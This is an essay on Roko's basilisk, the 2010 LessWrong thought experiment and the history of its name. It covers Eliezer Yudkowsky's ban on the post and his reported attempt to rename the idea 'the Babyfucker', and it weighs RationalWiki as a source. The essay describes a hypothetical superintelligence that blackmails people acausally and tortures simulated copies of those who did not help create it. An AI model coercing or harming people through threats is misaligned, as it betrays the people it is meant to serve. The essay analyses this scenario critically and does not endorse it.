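# Yudkowsky's name "the Babyfucker" for Roko's basilisk

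## What is Roko's basilisk, and how did it get its name?

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence that punishes people who knew it might one day exist and did not do all they could to help create it. A user called Roko posted it in July 2010 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI theory, had founded the year before. Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours and banned the subject from the site for about five years. According to the article *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a sceptical wiki written by volunteers, he later tried to rename the idea "the Babyfucker".

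### Roko's argument

Roko was writing for readers who shared a good deal of background, some of whom gave money to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), the organisation behind LessWrong. Roko was an intern at the institute at the time. The institute wanted the first AI far beyond human ability to be "Friendly", by which it meant that the AI would preserve what humans value. Yudkowsky proposed that the goal of such an AI should be coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which roughly means doing what humanity would want if people knew more and reasoned better.

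On 22 July 2010 Roko published a post about how total commitment to this cause strains an altruist's private life. The next day he published "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", which contained the argument.

Suppose the project succeeds and creates a well-meaning superintelligence. More than 150,000 people die every day, and the AI could have saved many of them had it arrived sooner, so it has a reason to want its creation brought forward. It cannot send anything back in time, but people who live before it can try to predict what it will do. If they predict that it will punish those who held back, fear may push them to give more now. The AI might therefore commit to a policy of punishment so that earlier people would foresee it and act on it.

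In Roko's scenario, the AI would punish "all potential donors who knew about existential risks" (threats to the survival of humanity) and who gave less than 100% of their disposable income to reducing them. People who ignored the subject would have a pleasant future, while "the least generous half" of those already trying to help would be in danger. He added that the AI would be especially likely to punish people who had thought about this argument, because they were better able to model the AI in their heads and so feel the threat. He granted that this would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

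Many of the targets would be long dead by then, so the AI would build simulations of them and punish those. Many LessWrong regulars believed that a sufficiently accurate copy of a person is that person, so the copy's pain would be the original person's pain. RationalWiki points out that the threat doesn't work on anyone who rejects this view.

The "trick" in the title was a way out. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky favoured, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, so a person who buys a lottery ticket wins in some branch. If that person has firmly resolved to give the winnings to AI research, then in Roko's scheme the price of the ticket pays the debt. When a commenter asked Roko whether he was actually doing this, he answered "sure".

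Roko saw the threat as a defect in CEV, and in the comments he gave it as a reason to replace CEV with a goal "that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers". LessWrong's current wiki page on the affair gives the same interpretation, that he concluded nobody should build a powerful AI that reasons like a utilitarian about humanity's extrapolated values, because such an AI would end up harming the people it was meant to serve. According to that page, RationalWiki's editors at first misread the post as an argument for Yudkowsky's programme.

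### Could such a threat work?

The idea of a threat from someone who does not yet exist comes from a dispute in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10; if both defect, each gets $1; if only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting pays better whatever the other player does ($15 against $10, or $1 against $0). Causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice physically causes, therefore recommends defecting.

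If a player faces an exact copy of themselves, the copy will make the same choice, so the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each, and cooperating looks like the better move. Causal decision theory still recommends defecting, because it treats the two choices as independent. Yudkowsky had proposed an alternative, timeless decision theory, which takes such correlations into account. Two agents who follow it, and who each know that the other does, can cooperate even if they never communicate and live centuries apart.

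Roko saw that the same reasoning might allow threats as well as bargains. LessWrong's page illustrates this with two agents, Alice and a later agent, Bob. Alice knows Bob's program exactly, so she can predict that he will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she does not. If she is also certain that Bob will one day exist, she seems forced to leave the money. This is acausal blackmail, a threat that works only because the victim predicts the blackmailer's behavior, with no contact between the two.

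The main objection on LessWrong was that Bob, the AI, has no reason to carry out the threat once he exists. Torturing people for what they failed to do would use up resources and could not make him exist any sooner. If Bob follows causal decision theory, he will see this and do nothing. Alice will know this from reading his program, so the threat will not influence her.

That reply is weaker than it looks, as Yudkowsky admitted when he discussed the argument on Reddit in 2014. The reply relies on causal decision theory, and most of the reasons for thinking that rational agents can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma are also reasons to doubt that an agent will always drop a threat once it is pointless. An agent that can bind itself to keep a promise against its own interest can presumably bind itself to carry out a threat in the same way.

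Yudkowsky's own answer was that a blackmailing AI would gain most if people believed its threat and it then spent no resources carrying it out. To rule out that bluff, the victim would have to know the AI's inner workings in great detail, and he wrote that "there is literally nobody on Earth, including me" who knows enough to be blackmailed in this way, even on purpose. Alice has Bob's source code, whereas a forum reader in 2010 had only a vague idea of a machine that nobody had designed. This seems the better objection, since it does not depend on which decision theory is right.

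An agent can also refuse to give in. If it will never yield to blackmail, and a blackmailer can predict this, threatening it is a waste of effort. In his first response to Roko, Yudkowsky described the "obvious equilibrium" as accepting the acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignoring the threats. This is sensible advice, but nobody had proved it as a theorem. LessWrong's page acknowledges that no one has formally defined an equilibrium free of blackmail, but adds that no one has shown that the newer decision theories give in to blackmail either.

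Roko's argument also shares a weakness with Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century case for living as though God exists because the possible punishment is so much worse than what belief requires one to give up. The usual reply to Pascal is that one can imagine many gods with opposite demands. In the original discussion, Yudkowsky likewise argued that one could just as reasonably postulate an opposing AI. According to RationalWiki, Roko himself accepted the comparison in 2020.

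### The deletion and the ban

Roko had mentioned in his post that one person at SIAI was already worried about this possibility "to the point of having terrible nightmares". Yudkowsky quoted the passage and replied, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot." In capital letters, he told Roko not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail him, because only such thinking could give them a motive to follow through. He said he was banning the post to spare people nightmares and to avoid giving distant superintelligences that motive. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try such thinking knew the "sufficient detail" it required, and he was not sure he knew it himself.

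According to RationalWiki, the post and all its comments were gone within four hours. Yudkowsky left a notice in their place with a simpler justification, which was that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He considered that enough for a shutdown even if everything in the post was false, as he hoped it was.

The ban was based on the idea of an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading information. Instructions for building a dangerous technology are an obvious example, but the term also covers material that triggers an individual's anxiety disorder. Yudkowsky's comment gave two reasons that involve different kinds of hazard. A frightening idea can cause nightmares whether or not it is sound, but it can give a future AI a motive for blackmail only if something in the argument works. Readers could easily conclude from the capital letters that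 Yudkowsky thought it did, though he later rejected that interpretation at length.

Roko left the site and deleted everything he had written on it. He came back briefly in December 2010 to say he wished he "had never learned about any of these ideas", and put the probability that worried him at about 1 in 500. Moderators kept removing discussion of the subject. RationalWiki says the removed comments were mostly counterarguments, which left anxious readers with less to reassure them. LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015, long after the story had spread elsewhere.

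It is hard to say how many people the basilisk frightened. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong's wider readership, about 1,600 people answered a question about whether they had ever felt any anxiety about it. Of these, 79.4% said no, 8.8% said yes, and 11.8% said yes, but only because they worry about everything. Respondents chose whether to take part, so the figures are a rough guide at best. They are consistent with both LessWrong's claim that most users rejected the argument and RationalWiki's claim that it distressed a minority.

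### From "the Forbidden Post" to "Roko's basilisk"

Roko did not call his idea a basilisk. In European legend, the basilisk is a serpent that kills with a glance. The British science fiction writer David Langford borrowed the word for his 1988 story "BLIT", in which a man named Robbo commits terrorism by painting on walls a basilisk, an image that destroys the mind of anyone who sees it. According to RationalWiki, a LessWrong user, jimrandomh, pointed out the likeness in a comment under Roko's post before it was deleted, and "the Forbidden Post" became a common label in the following months.

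The comparison with Langford's image was apt in one respect. Roko had argued that people became exposed to the AI by knowing about it, and commenters complained that he had put them at risk by letting them read the post. The word stuck, and users arguing over the ban routinely wrote of "the basilisk". One extended the metaphor by tallying which readers had looked at it and turned to stone.

RationalWiki credits the full name to a user called cousin_it, in a comment of 13 February 2011. He was commenting on *BOOK DRAFT*, a LessWrong post that offered the opening of a planned book on ethics and superintelligence. The book was to include objections to CEV, and someone asked its author for a concrete way CEV could fail. Cousin_it, puzzled that anyone needed to ask, replied that "Roko's basilisk is a failure mode of CEV" and that he knew of no work at SIAI that dealt with it. He did not explain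 the phrase, and nobody in the discussion asked what it meant, so it may well have been in use already. Moderators had been deleting comments on the subject for months, and any earlier uses could have been deleted too.

The reply very probably came from Yudkowsky, since another commenter addresses its writer as someone whose "life's work" was CEV. He answered that the basilisk Roko had proposed "is not and never was the problem in Roko's post", and that he did not expect CEV to produce it. If it did, he said, a general safeguard would catch it, such as a final review that could stop the AI from running at all. He disputed what cousin_it had said about the basilisk, but used the word "basilisk" himself without complaint.

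For some time, few people used the name. RationalWiki, citing Google search data, says that "Roko's basilisk" began to trend only in late 2012, more than two years after the post.

To a newcomer, the name suggests a monster and a secret that is dangerous to look at. Roko was writing about charitable donations, decision theory and a flaw in a plan for safe AI, none of which the name hints at. The name also implies that learning of the idea harms a person, which is the most disputed claim about it. Crediting the idea to Roko is only partly fair. Stuart Armstrong, another LessWrong contributor, had written about acausal blackmail in March 2010, crediting the idea to a talk by Yudkowsky at an SIAI workshop, and according to RationalWiki people at the institute were discussing something like the basilisk by July. One commenter under *BOOK DRAFT* thought the whole label was wrong because Roko "did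 not originally propose a basilisk at all", only a new solution to an obscure problem in game theory.

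## What is recorded of the name "the Babyfucker"?

The only known record of the name is a short passage in RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, in its account of what followed the 2010 ban. According to the article, two and a half years after Roko's post, Yudkowsky started "an official LessWrong uncensored thread" on Reddit, where the ban did not apply, and "finally participated in discussion concerning the basilisk". There he called the basilisk "the Babyfucker". The article describes this as "emotionally-charged terminology" for something that "already had an accepted name", and attributes it to a "habit of spurious neologism". It adds that he kept telling his opponents their arguments were flawed but would not explain why.

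This secondhand summary doesn't quote the sentence in which Yudkowsky used the name, or report any reason he gave for it. The article has 96 numbered references, several of them to Reddit comments, but the editors attached none to this passage. A reader can't tell from it whether he used the name once or many times, or whether he meant it seriously. The editors' phrase "attempted to introduce" could describe either a considered proposal to rename the idea or one angry remark that nobody took up.

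It is unclear whether Yudkowsky was naming Roko's argument or the AI that does the punishing. RationalWiki uses "the basilisk" for both. If he meant the argument, he was insulting an idea and perhaps the people spreading it, whereas if he meant the AI, he was morally condemning a machine that tortures people.

The passage is wrong, or at least misleading, in saying that Yudkowsky "finally" joined the discussion in the Reddit thread. He had very probably answered cousin_it on the subject in February 2011, and the article's own references include his comments connected with the affair from December 2010 and July 2012.

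The editors are right that the idea already had a name. On 23 February 2013 a blogger copied part of RationalWiki's article, by then titled *Roko's basilisk*. The science fiction writer Charles Stross published a post called "Roko's Basilisk wants YOU" the same day. The extract does not contain the new name, but it covers only the argument and the origin of the word "basilisk", so it doesn't help date the editors' passage about Reddit.

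### When and where did he use it?

RationalWiki's estimate of two and a half years after Roko's post of 23 July 2010 gives late January 2013, which is about two weeks too early. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, dates Yudkowsky's post "Official LW uncensored thread (on Reddit)" to 5 February 2013 at 8:04 pm. A spreadsheet of his posts compiled by riceissa, in *Eliezer Yudkowsky's non-sequence posts on LessWrong*, has the same time. Both presumably take it from LessWrong's own data, so they count as one source, but a good one.

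The listing confirms that the thread existed and that Yudkowsky announced it himself, calling it "official" and "uncensored." It does not confirm what he wrote in the thread. It dates only the announcement, and the comment with the new name could have come days or weeks later, so "early 2013" is about as precise as the evidence allows.

He opened the thread while LessWrong's users were arguing about moderation. Six weeks earlier, on 26 December 2012, he had published *meta deletion policy*, a short post linking to an attempt to write down his informal rules for deleting things. One commenter pointed out that the new rules did not cover the basilisk, although moderators were removing discussion of it. The rules' section on information hazards stated that it did not apply to mental health. Another commenter, who had run a mailing list for a decade with almost no moderation, wanted a similar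 approach on LessWrong but felt "powerless to do anything about it".

A thread on another site let these critics argue while LessWrong's rules stayed the same. Yudkowsky may have opened it for that reason, though this is a guess. LessWrong users seem to have welcomed it. The announcement has 97 points on GreaterWrong, more than any other post listed between 29 January and 5 February. It drew only 18 comments on LessWrong, which is consistent with the discussion having moved to Reddit.

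Some versions of the story date the renaming to about 2014 and place it partly on r/Futurology, a Reddit forum about the future. Yudkowsky did discuss the basilisk there in August 2014, which probably explains the confusion, but no source found so far places the new name in that discussion. His writing from that year also counts against the later date. In the 2014 Reddit comment that LessWrong's wiki page reproduces, he asks "What's the truth about Roko's Basilisk?" and uses that name throughout. In July 2014, on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, he compared "Roko's Basilisk" to the Necronomicon, the forbidden book in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. Both were obvious places to use a new name if he had been trying to replace the old one that year.

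### What was he trying to do?

RationalWiki's editors write only that Yudkowsky liked inventing terms. A natural explanation, which they do not give, is that he wanted to stop a catchy name from spreading. "Roko's basilisk" sounds like the title of a fantasy story, while many people would hesitate to say or print "the Babyfucker".

The timing gives the theory some support. Yudkowsky accepted the word "basilisk" in 2011, when the full name "Roko's basilisk" was still obscure, and he opened the Reddit thread only a few months after the full name began to trend on Google. If he came to dislike the name because it was catching on, we would expect him to look for another around then.

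Yudkowsky explained the ban on Reddit in 2014, and LessWrong's page quotes his explanation at length. He wrote that he had been "caught flatfooted in surprise" by Roko's post. Roko believed he had found an idea that would cause future AIs to torture anyone who thought of it, and had promptly put it on the public internet. Yudkowsky was indignant and "very foolishly yelled at him". He said that he had not thought Roko was right, and that his mistake was failing to make that clear while he was yelling.

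Yudkowsky had dismissed Roko's claim about CEV as a red herring and had automatically started thinking about the whole class of similar scenarios, including some that looked quite different. He worried that somebody might find a version of the argument that escaped the known objections. Such a version could only hurt the people who understood it, because no version offered any benefit to anyone.

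Yudkowsky therefore thought it did not matter how likely the idea was to be true. If an idea has some chance p of causing harm H and no chance of doing good, the expected result of spreading it is −pH, which is negative however small p is. He called showing people the basilisk "a fundamentally crap thing to do" and compared it to painting Langford's deadly image on walls.

This reasoning shows that publishing the idea has a negative expected value, but it overlooks that deleting a post can also do harm, for instance by drawing attention to it or by leaving frightened readers without the counterarguments. That harm has to be compared with pH, so the size of p matters a great deal. Yudkowsky half acknowledged this when he wrote that he would have kept quiet had he known how the affair would "blow up".

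If talking about the idea does no good, someone who reasons in this way might well want to give it a name that people are embarrassed to repeat. But the same explanation also fits a simpler motive, disgust. Yudkowsky thought it was vile to expose people to such an idea, and he was angry that critics thought he expected a Friendly AI to torture anyone. In an undated Reddit comment that RationalWiki quotes, he asked "what kind of monster or idiot do people take me for?" A person in that mood could choose an obscene name without planning how it would affect the idea's popularity.

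The setting further complicates the suppression theory, because Yudkowsky used the word in a thread he had opened for people to discuss banned subjects. He might still have wanted a less attractive label for the idea while letting people argue about it in one place. But he wrote his explanation about a year and a half after the Reddit thread opened, it concerns a decision he made in 2010, and he doesn't refer to the choice of a name in it. The explanation makes the suppression theory plausible but doesn't confirm it.

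### How far can RationalWiki be trusted?

RationalWiki's editors have been open about their opinion of Yudkowsky. In their article on his forum, *LessWrong*, they introduce the basilisk affair with the sentence "The absurdities involved beggar belief." Their overall verdict on the site is that "the good bits are not original and the original bits are not good", though they call its best content "articulate, innovative, and thoughtful" and credit its members with sometimes changing their minds when they hear a good argument.

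The same article has a standing complaint that LessWrong's users invent new words for things philosophers named long ago. They use "requiredism" for compatibilism, the view that free will can exist in a deterministic world, and "the fallacy of gray" for what others call the continuum fallacy. The editors call the result a "series of superfluous neologisms". They present "the Babyfucker" as another example, but it is a strange one because it is an obscenity, while "requiredism" is a dry technical term for a respectable position in philosophy. The editors may have taken an outburst, or a joke, and fitted it to a criticism they were already making.

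Part of the hostility may have been personal. *Reliable Sources*, a long and critical profile by tracingwoodgrains of RationalWiki's system administrator, David Gerard, describes him as having edited the wiki more than 30,000 times and spent years mocking LessWrong's circle online. The profile is partisan, and tracingwoodgrains admits to being a close onlooker with "strong opinions about the matter". Gerard also seems to have been a regular on LessWrong. A user called David_Gerard posted there on 5 February 2013, less than two hours after Yudkowsky announced the uncensored thread. People connected with RationalWiki were thus well placed to read the thread as it happened. The article does not identify who wrote the passage about the name.

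The wiki's editors have a mixed record on Roko's argument. According to LessWrong's page, the wiki's coverage began a few months after the deletion, when an anonymous editor wrote that LessWrong was hiding an idea too horrible to know about and added, "Yes they really do believe that." The editor had inferred this from Yudkowsky's angry comment and was wrong about most of the forum's users.

Roko described what Yudkowsky's proposed AI might do as a reason not to build it. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, Roko answered that he was on the mob's side. Later editors mistook his description of what the AI might do for an appeal for donations. Using a threat to raise money is a much more serious charge than publishing a bad argument.

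News sites later repeated the mistaken version, and one told its readers that the moral of the story was to help the robots. LessWrong's page similarly complains that other publications claimed the forum's users took the basilisk seriously, but offered no evidence beyond the moderators' behavior. The page also blames the ban, which prevented people who understood Roko's post from explaining it on LessWrong, so RationalWiki remained the main source for several years.

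The later version of *Roko's basilisk* corrects part of the mistake by acknowledging that Roko wanted to point out a possible flaw in CEV. But its introduction still presents the basilisk as a suggestion that people should "financially support" the development of such an AI, so a reader who stops there will be left with the old misunderstanding.

The editors exaggerate a source in another passage. They write that some donors to the institute had partners who threatened to leave them for giving away too much of the couple's money. Their footnote quotes Roko describing someone "vitally important" to the movement whose partner wanted them to take less part in it, and the editors concede there that "the quote does not mention money". The passage about the new name has no footnote, so readers can't check it for exaggeration in the same way.

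The editors seem more reliable when they quote directly. Their text of Yudkowsky's furious 2010 comment matches the one on LessWrong's page, down to a missing space between two words. One page may have copied the other, so the match isn't independent confirmation, but Yudkowsky has confirmed that he yelled at Roko and called him an idiot. The editors also kept screenshots and saved copies of material that LessWrong's moderators had deleted, which suggests they cared about having their opponents' exact words.

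Even the editors' complaint that Yudkowsky would not explain his objections in the Reddit thread sounds accurate. In 2014 he gave some of his reasons "with some reluctance", and wrote that experts should not explain why a particular version of a dangerous idea fails, in case somebody finds a way to repair it. The editors reported his behavior correctly but wrote "ostensibly" before his reason, as if he were making it up.

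Given this pattern, Yudkowsky probably did write "the Babyfucker", a distinctive word that the editors put in quotation marks. Their claim that he was trying to establish it as a term is less certain, because it depends on how they interpreted comments they did not quote.

No independent account of the name has turned up. LessWrong's page quotes Yudkowsky's Reddit comments at length but omits the name, though its sympathetic editors had little reason to include something so embarrassing. RationalWiki's own article *LessWrong* also omits it, despite having a section on the basilisk and a paragraph of complaints about invented words.

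## Did the new name backfire?

The name did not catch on. It probably made no difference to how far the idea spread, because people were already searching for "Roko's basilisk" before Yudkowsky opened the Reddit thread. There is almost no evidence that the name made the spread or the ridicule worse. Yudkowsky's ban did backfire, and it is easy to blame the name for damage the ban did.

### Which name did people use afterwards?

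The best-known accounts from 2014 onwards all use the old name. On 15 June 2014 a user of the discussion site MetaFilter introduced readers to "Roko's Basilisk" in a post titled *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm*, with a passage that also appears in RationalWiki's article. A month later Slate published David Auerbach's "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" and asked in the subtitle why techno-futurists were "so freaked out by Roko's Basilisk".

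In November 2014 Randall Munroe's webcomic xkcd ran a strip about the AI-box experiment, in which an AI tries to talk a human into letting it out of confinement. The strip's hover text mentioned Roko's basilisk. LessWrong's users discussed the strip in *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, where one joked that the forum had been "rokorolled". Yudkowsky used the old name too. According to RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, he joked that future superintelligences would sentence people who talked about the idea to "an eternity of forum posts about Roko's Basilisk".

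When LessWrong lifted its ban in October 2015, it published a wiki page about the affair called "Roko's basilisk". The same year, the musician Grimes released a video with a character named Rococo Basilisk, whom she described as doomed to eternal torture by an AI but also "kind of like Marie Antoinette". The character's name is a pun on rococo, the ornate style of eighteenth-century France, and works only with Roko's name. Elon Musk made the same pun in 2018, found that Grimes had already made it, and contacted her. Their relationship led to articles such as The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*.

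Scholars adopted the name as well. The anthropologist Beth Singler used it in the title of *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a journal article about religious themes in the discussion of superintelligence. In 2025 the New York Times reported that Ziz LaSota, the central figure of the fringe group the Zizians, had been preoccupied with Roko's basilisk. LaSota feared that a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her for trying to save the world. That is nearly the reverse of Roko's scenario, in which a friendly AI punishes people for not trying hard enough. By then people were using the name for various frightening ideas about future AIs, including some Roko never proposed.

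The replacement understandably failed. If Yudkowsky wanted a name that people would be embarrassed to repeat, it could hardly displace one they enjoyed repeating. He also had no control over the sites where people were discussing the idea. A few days before he opened the Reddit thread, the Singularity Institute had renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and that name stuck. But an organisation can put a new name on its own website and publications, and nobody could do that for the basilisk.

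### Did it affect how far the idea spread?

Google searches for the old name had been rising since late 2012, and journalists had found the story before then. In July 2012 the technology site BetaBeat published an article about New York's futurists. RationalWiki's editors cite it for an example of LessWrong members still avoiding the subject in conversation.

The basilisk got more attention 18 days after the thread opened, when Charles Stross published his post about it. One of his readers compared it to The Game, a mind game that people lose by thinking about it, and told Stross on Twitter, "I retweeted so all my friends lost too." The Reddit thread may have brought the subject to Stross's attention, although nothing found so far connects the two. If it did, he probably noticed because Yudkowsky had opened a public discussion, not because of the name Yudkowsky used in it.

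The 2016 survey of LessWrong's readers gives a rough idea of how many people could have come across the new name. The organisers asked where respondents had read Roko's argument, and 1,590 people answered:

| Where they read it | Share |
|---|---|
| Roko's post on LessWrong | 20.2% |
| RationalWiki | 19.6% |
| LessWrong's wiki | 14.6% |
| Word of mouth | 13.9% |
| Reddit | 10.7% |
| A news article | 4.4% |
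| xkcd | 3.8% |
| Somewhere else | 12.1% |

The new name's only known appearances are on Reddit and RationalWiki, which together account for about 30% of the answers. Many of the Reddit readers may have seen a different thread. On RationalWiki, the name comes well after the explanation of Roko's argument. Readers who saw it there had already found the article, so the name can hardly have drawn them to it.

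Stross, Slate, xkcd and Grimes obviously caused the later bursts of publicity, and no trace of the new name has turned up in any of them. This doesn't prove that the name had no effect, since somebody may have heard an odd, obscene word and looked it up.

### The ban and the Streisand effect

The Streisand effect occurs when an attempt to suppress information makes more people aware of it. In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued a photographer for $50 million over an aerial picture that showed her Malibu house. Before the lawsuit, the picture had been downloaded six times, twice by her own lawyers. After news of the case spread, more than 420,000 people visited the site hosting it in a month. One explanation is psychological reactance, in which people want information more once they know someone is withholding it.

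LessWrong's wiki page acknowledges the ban on the basilisk had the opposite of its intended effect. *Redux*, an essay on the science blog The Last Word on Nothing, is a good example of reactance, the urge to resist a restriction. The writer quotes Yudkowsky's notice about "psychological damage", adds "Intrigued? Yeah, me too", and sets out to understand the idea despite the warnings.

Some LessWrong users reacted more angrily. In December 2010 one of them threatened to email right-wing bloggers each time the moderators deleted a post, hoping to encourage harmful regulation that would make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely. Yudkowsky, who had advised people to ignore blackmail from future AIs, didn't give in to the threat.

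The ban also helped create the article that made the basilisk famous. RationalWiki originally mentioned the idea only in its article about LessWrong. Because hardly any other site discussed it, distressed LessWrong readers began emailing the wiki's editors for help, and the editors say they wrote the article *Roko's basilisk* in response. In *Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama* (2022), a LessWrong user writes that RationalWiki ranked high in Google's results, so people who searched for LessWrong found the story, and journalists writing about the forum made sure to mention it. The user notes that some people call this the Streisand effect and others "citogenesis", a joke term for a claim that gains credibility as one publication copies it from another.

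Deleting the post even made RationalWiki its archive, so Singler had to refer readers to copies there when she cited Roko's original text and Yudkowsky's furious reply.

By 2016 the ban had plainly failed to keep the idea from LessWrong's readers. In that year's survey, 73.2% of respondents said they knew what the basilisk was and another 7.6% had heard of it. The survey doesn't show how many would have known about it without a ban. RationalWiki's editors point out that users often posted strange extrapolations of LessWrong's ideas, and that other users downvoted and ignored almost all of them. Roko's post might have gone the same way, although a story about an AI that tortures people for reading about it was unusually likely to attract attention.

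A LessWrong commenter called Houshalter objected to drawing general lessons from cases like this. If suppression works, nobody hears about it, so most known cases will be failures. Houshalter suggested it might work 99% of the time. Suppose moderators try to suppress 1,000 things and fail with ten. If all ten failures become famous and five of the successes come to light, an observer will know of fifteen attempts and conclude that two-thirds failed, when the true figure is 1%.

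Houshalter's examples came from Reddit, where moderators can remove a comment without telling its writer. On one large technology forum, a program deleted every post about Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. Another commenter doubted that active users would stay unaware for long, and asked whether there was any way to show Houshalter's claim that the Streisand effect was false.

One way to reduce the problem is to start with a set of suppressed items instead of the famous failures. In 2025, researchers who compared banned books in the United States with similar titles found that circulation of the banned books rose by 12% on average. This suggests that public bans tend to backfire, but usually on a much smaller scale than Streisand's lawsuit.

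Houshalter's argument is a good reason not to assume that suppression always fails. Yudkowsky's ban did fail, though, and the Reddit examples suggest that this was partly because it was so conspicuous. He shouted at Roko in capital letters, announced that he was banning the post, and left a notice where it had been. Deleting the post quietly would have been a better way to make the idea disappear.

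Rob Bensinger, who announced the end of the ban on LessWrong, made a similar criticism. He argued that if Yudkowsky thought somebody might repair Roko's argument and make it dangerous, he should not have drawn attention to it by scolding Roko in public. Otherwise, in his view, a long ban was a poor way to teach people to be careful with information that really is dangerous.

### Did the name add to the ridicule?

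The only known mockery of the name is one sentence in a very long RationalWiki article, which refers to Yudkowsky's "spurious neologism". His 2010 reply to Roko was easier to mock, and the philosopher Nick Land called it "among the most gloriously gone texts of modern times".

The later jokes didn't depend on the new name either. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a post on Freethought Blogs, calls the idea "basically a meme used to mock" LessWrong or technology enthusiasts in general, and adds that it isn't clear how seriously people ever took it. The joke is that clever people were supposedly afraid of an absurd idea, and the ban was the main evidence that they were.

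LessWrong's readers were aware of the embarrassment. In the site's 2016 survey, just over half of respondents said that thought experiments like the basilisk were not dangerous. Among the rest, the most popular answer, chosen by 253 people, was that such ideas "make everybody involved look foolish". Only 63 saw the danger purely in the decision theory.

Only about a fifth of respondents said they had ever felt anxious about the basilisk, but the answers depended heavily on the wording. When the organisers asked for the longest time people had spent worrying about it, 804 of 1,518 (53%) reported at least a few seconds. For 711 of those, the longest spell was an hour or less. Four people said they had worried for years.

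None of this can measure the new name's effect. The organisers didn't ask about it, and they have no comparable figures from before February 2013. The volunteers who answered mostly had some connection with LessWrong, whereas much of the ridicule came from outsiders. Anxiety is also a poor measure of publicity or ridicule, since a person can hear about the basilisk, laugh at it and never worry. To isolate the name's effect, somebody would have to compare people who had heard it with similar people who had heard only the old one.

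### What else could Yudkowsky have done?

Yudkowsky responded to the xkcd strip with a long Reddit comment attacking RationalWiki, which the strip had not mentioned. The forum's moderators removed the comment, telling him not to bring his "personal vendetta" there, and later restored an edited version. In *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, LessWrong's users debated how he should have handled it.

One of them thought he could not win. If he kept quiet, people would say he was hiding something, and if he answered, he would give his critics what they wanted. A joke would look unrepentant, while a serious reply would suggest he took the basilisk too seriously. Others replied that he could still limit the damage and could always say nothing.

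An anonymous commenter suggested an amused apology, written in Yudkowsky's voice. In it, he admits that he overreacted, says that everyone else then overreacted to him, and invites readers to look at his more sensible work. This would probably have been received better than an angry attack on a wiki. But the draft also has him say that he never took the basilisk seriously, which is not quite true. He had rejected Roko's version but worried that somebody might find one that worked, and critics could easily have quoted his 2010 comment against him.

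Another user wanted to adopt the basilisk as a mascot and sell plush ones to raise money for MIRI. If anyone accused LessWrong of being terrified of the basilisk, members would cheerfully agree and offer to sell them one. Someone objected that the forum already had a mascot, the paperclip, from a well-known thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. The plan might have disarmed some critics, but it would have advertised an idea that Yudkowsky wanted people to leave alone, and readers who had been frightened might not have enjoyed the joke. GreaterWrong has something similar, a helper in the display settings that introduces itself as "Bobby the Basilisk".

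The most practical proposal was a page explaining what LessWrong's users actually thought of Roko's argument. RationalWiki's article was at the top of Google's results, while Yudkowsky's replies were scattered through comment threads. One commenter said that such scattered replies would convince fewer people than a well-presented article, even a misleading one. Another wanted the page to avoid jargon, sarcasm and hurt feelings, so anyone could link to it whenever the subject came up.

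LessWrong published such a page 11 months later, when it lifted the ban. The page had to use the name "Roko's basilisk" because people were searching Google for that name.
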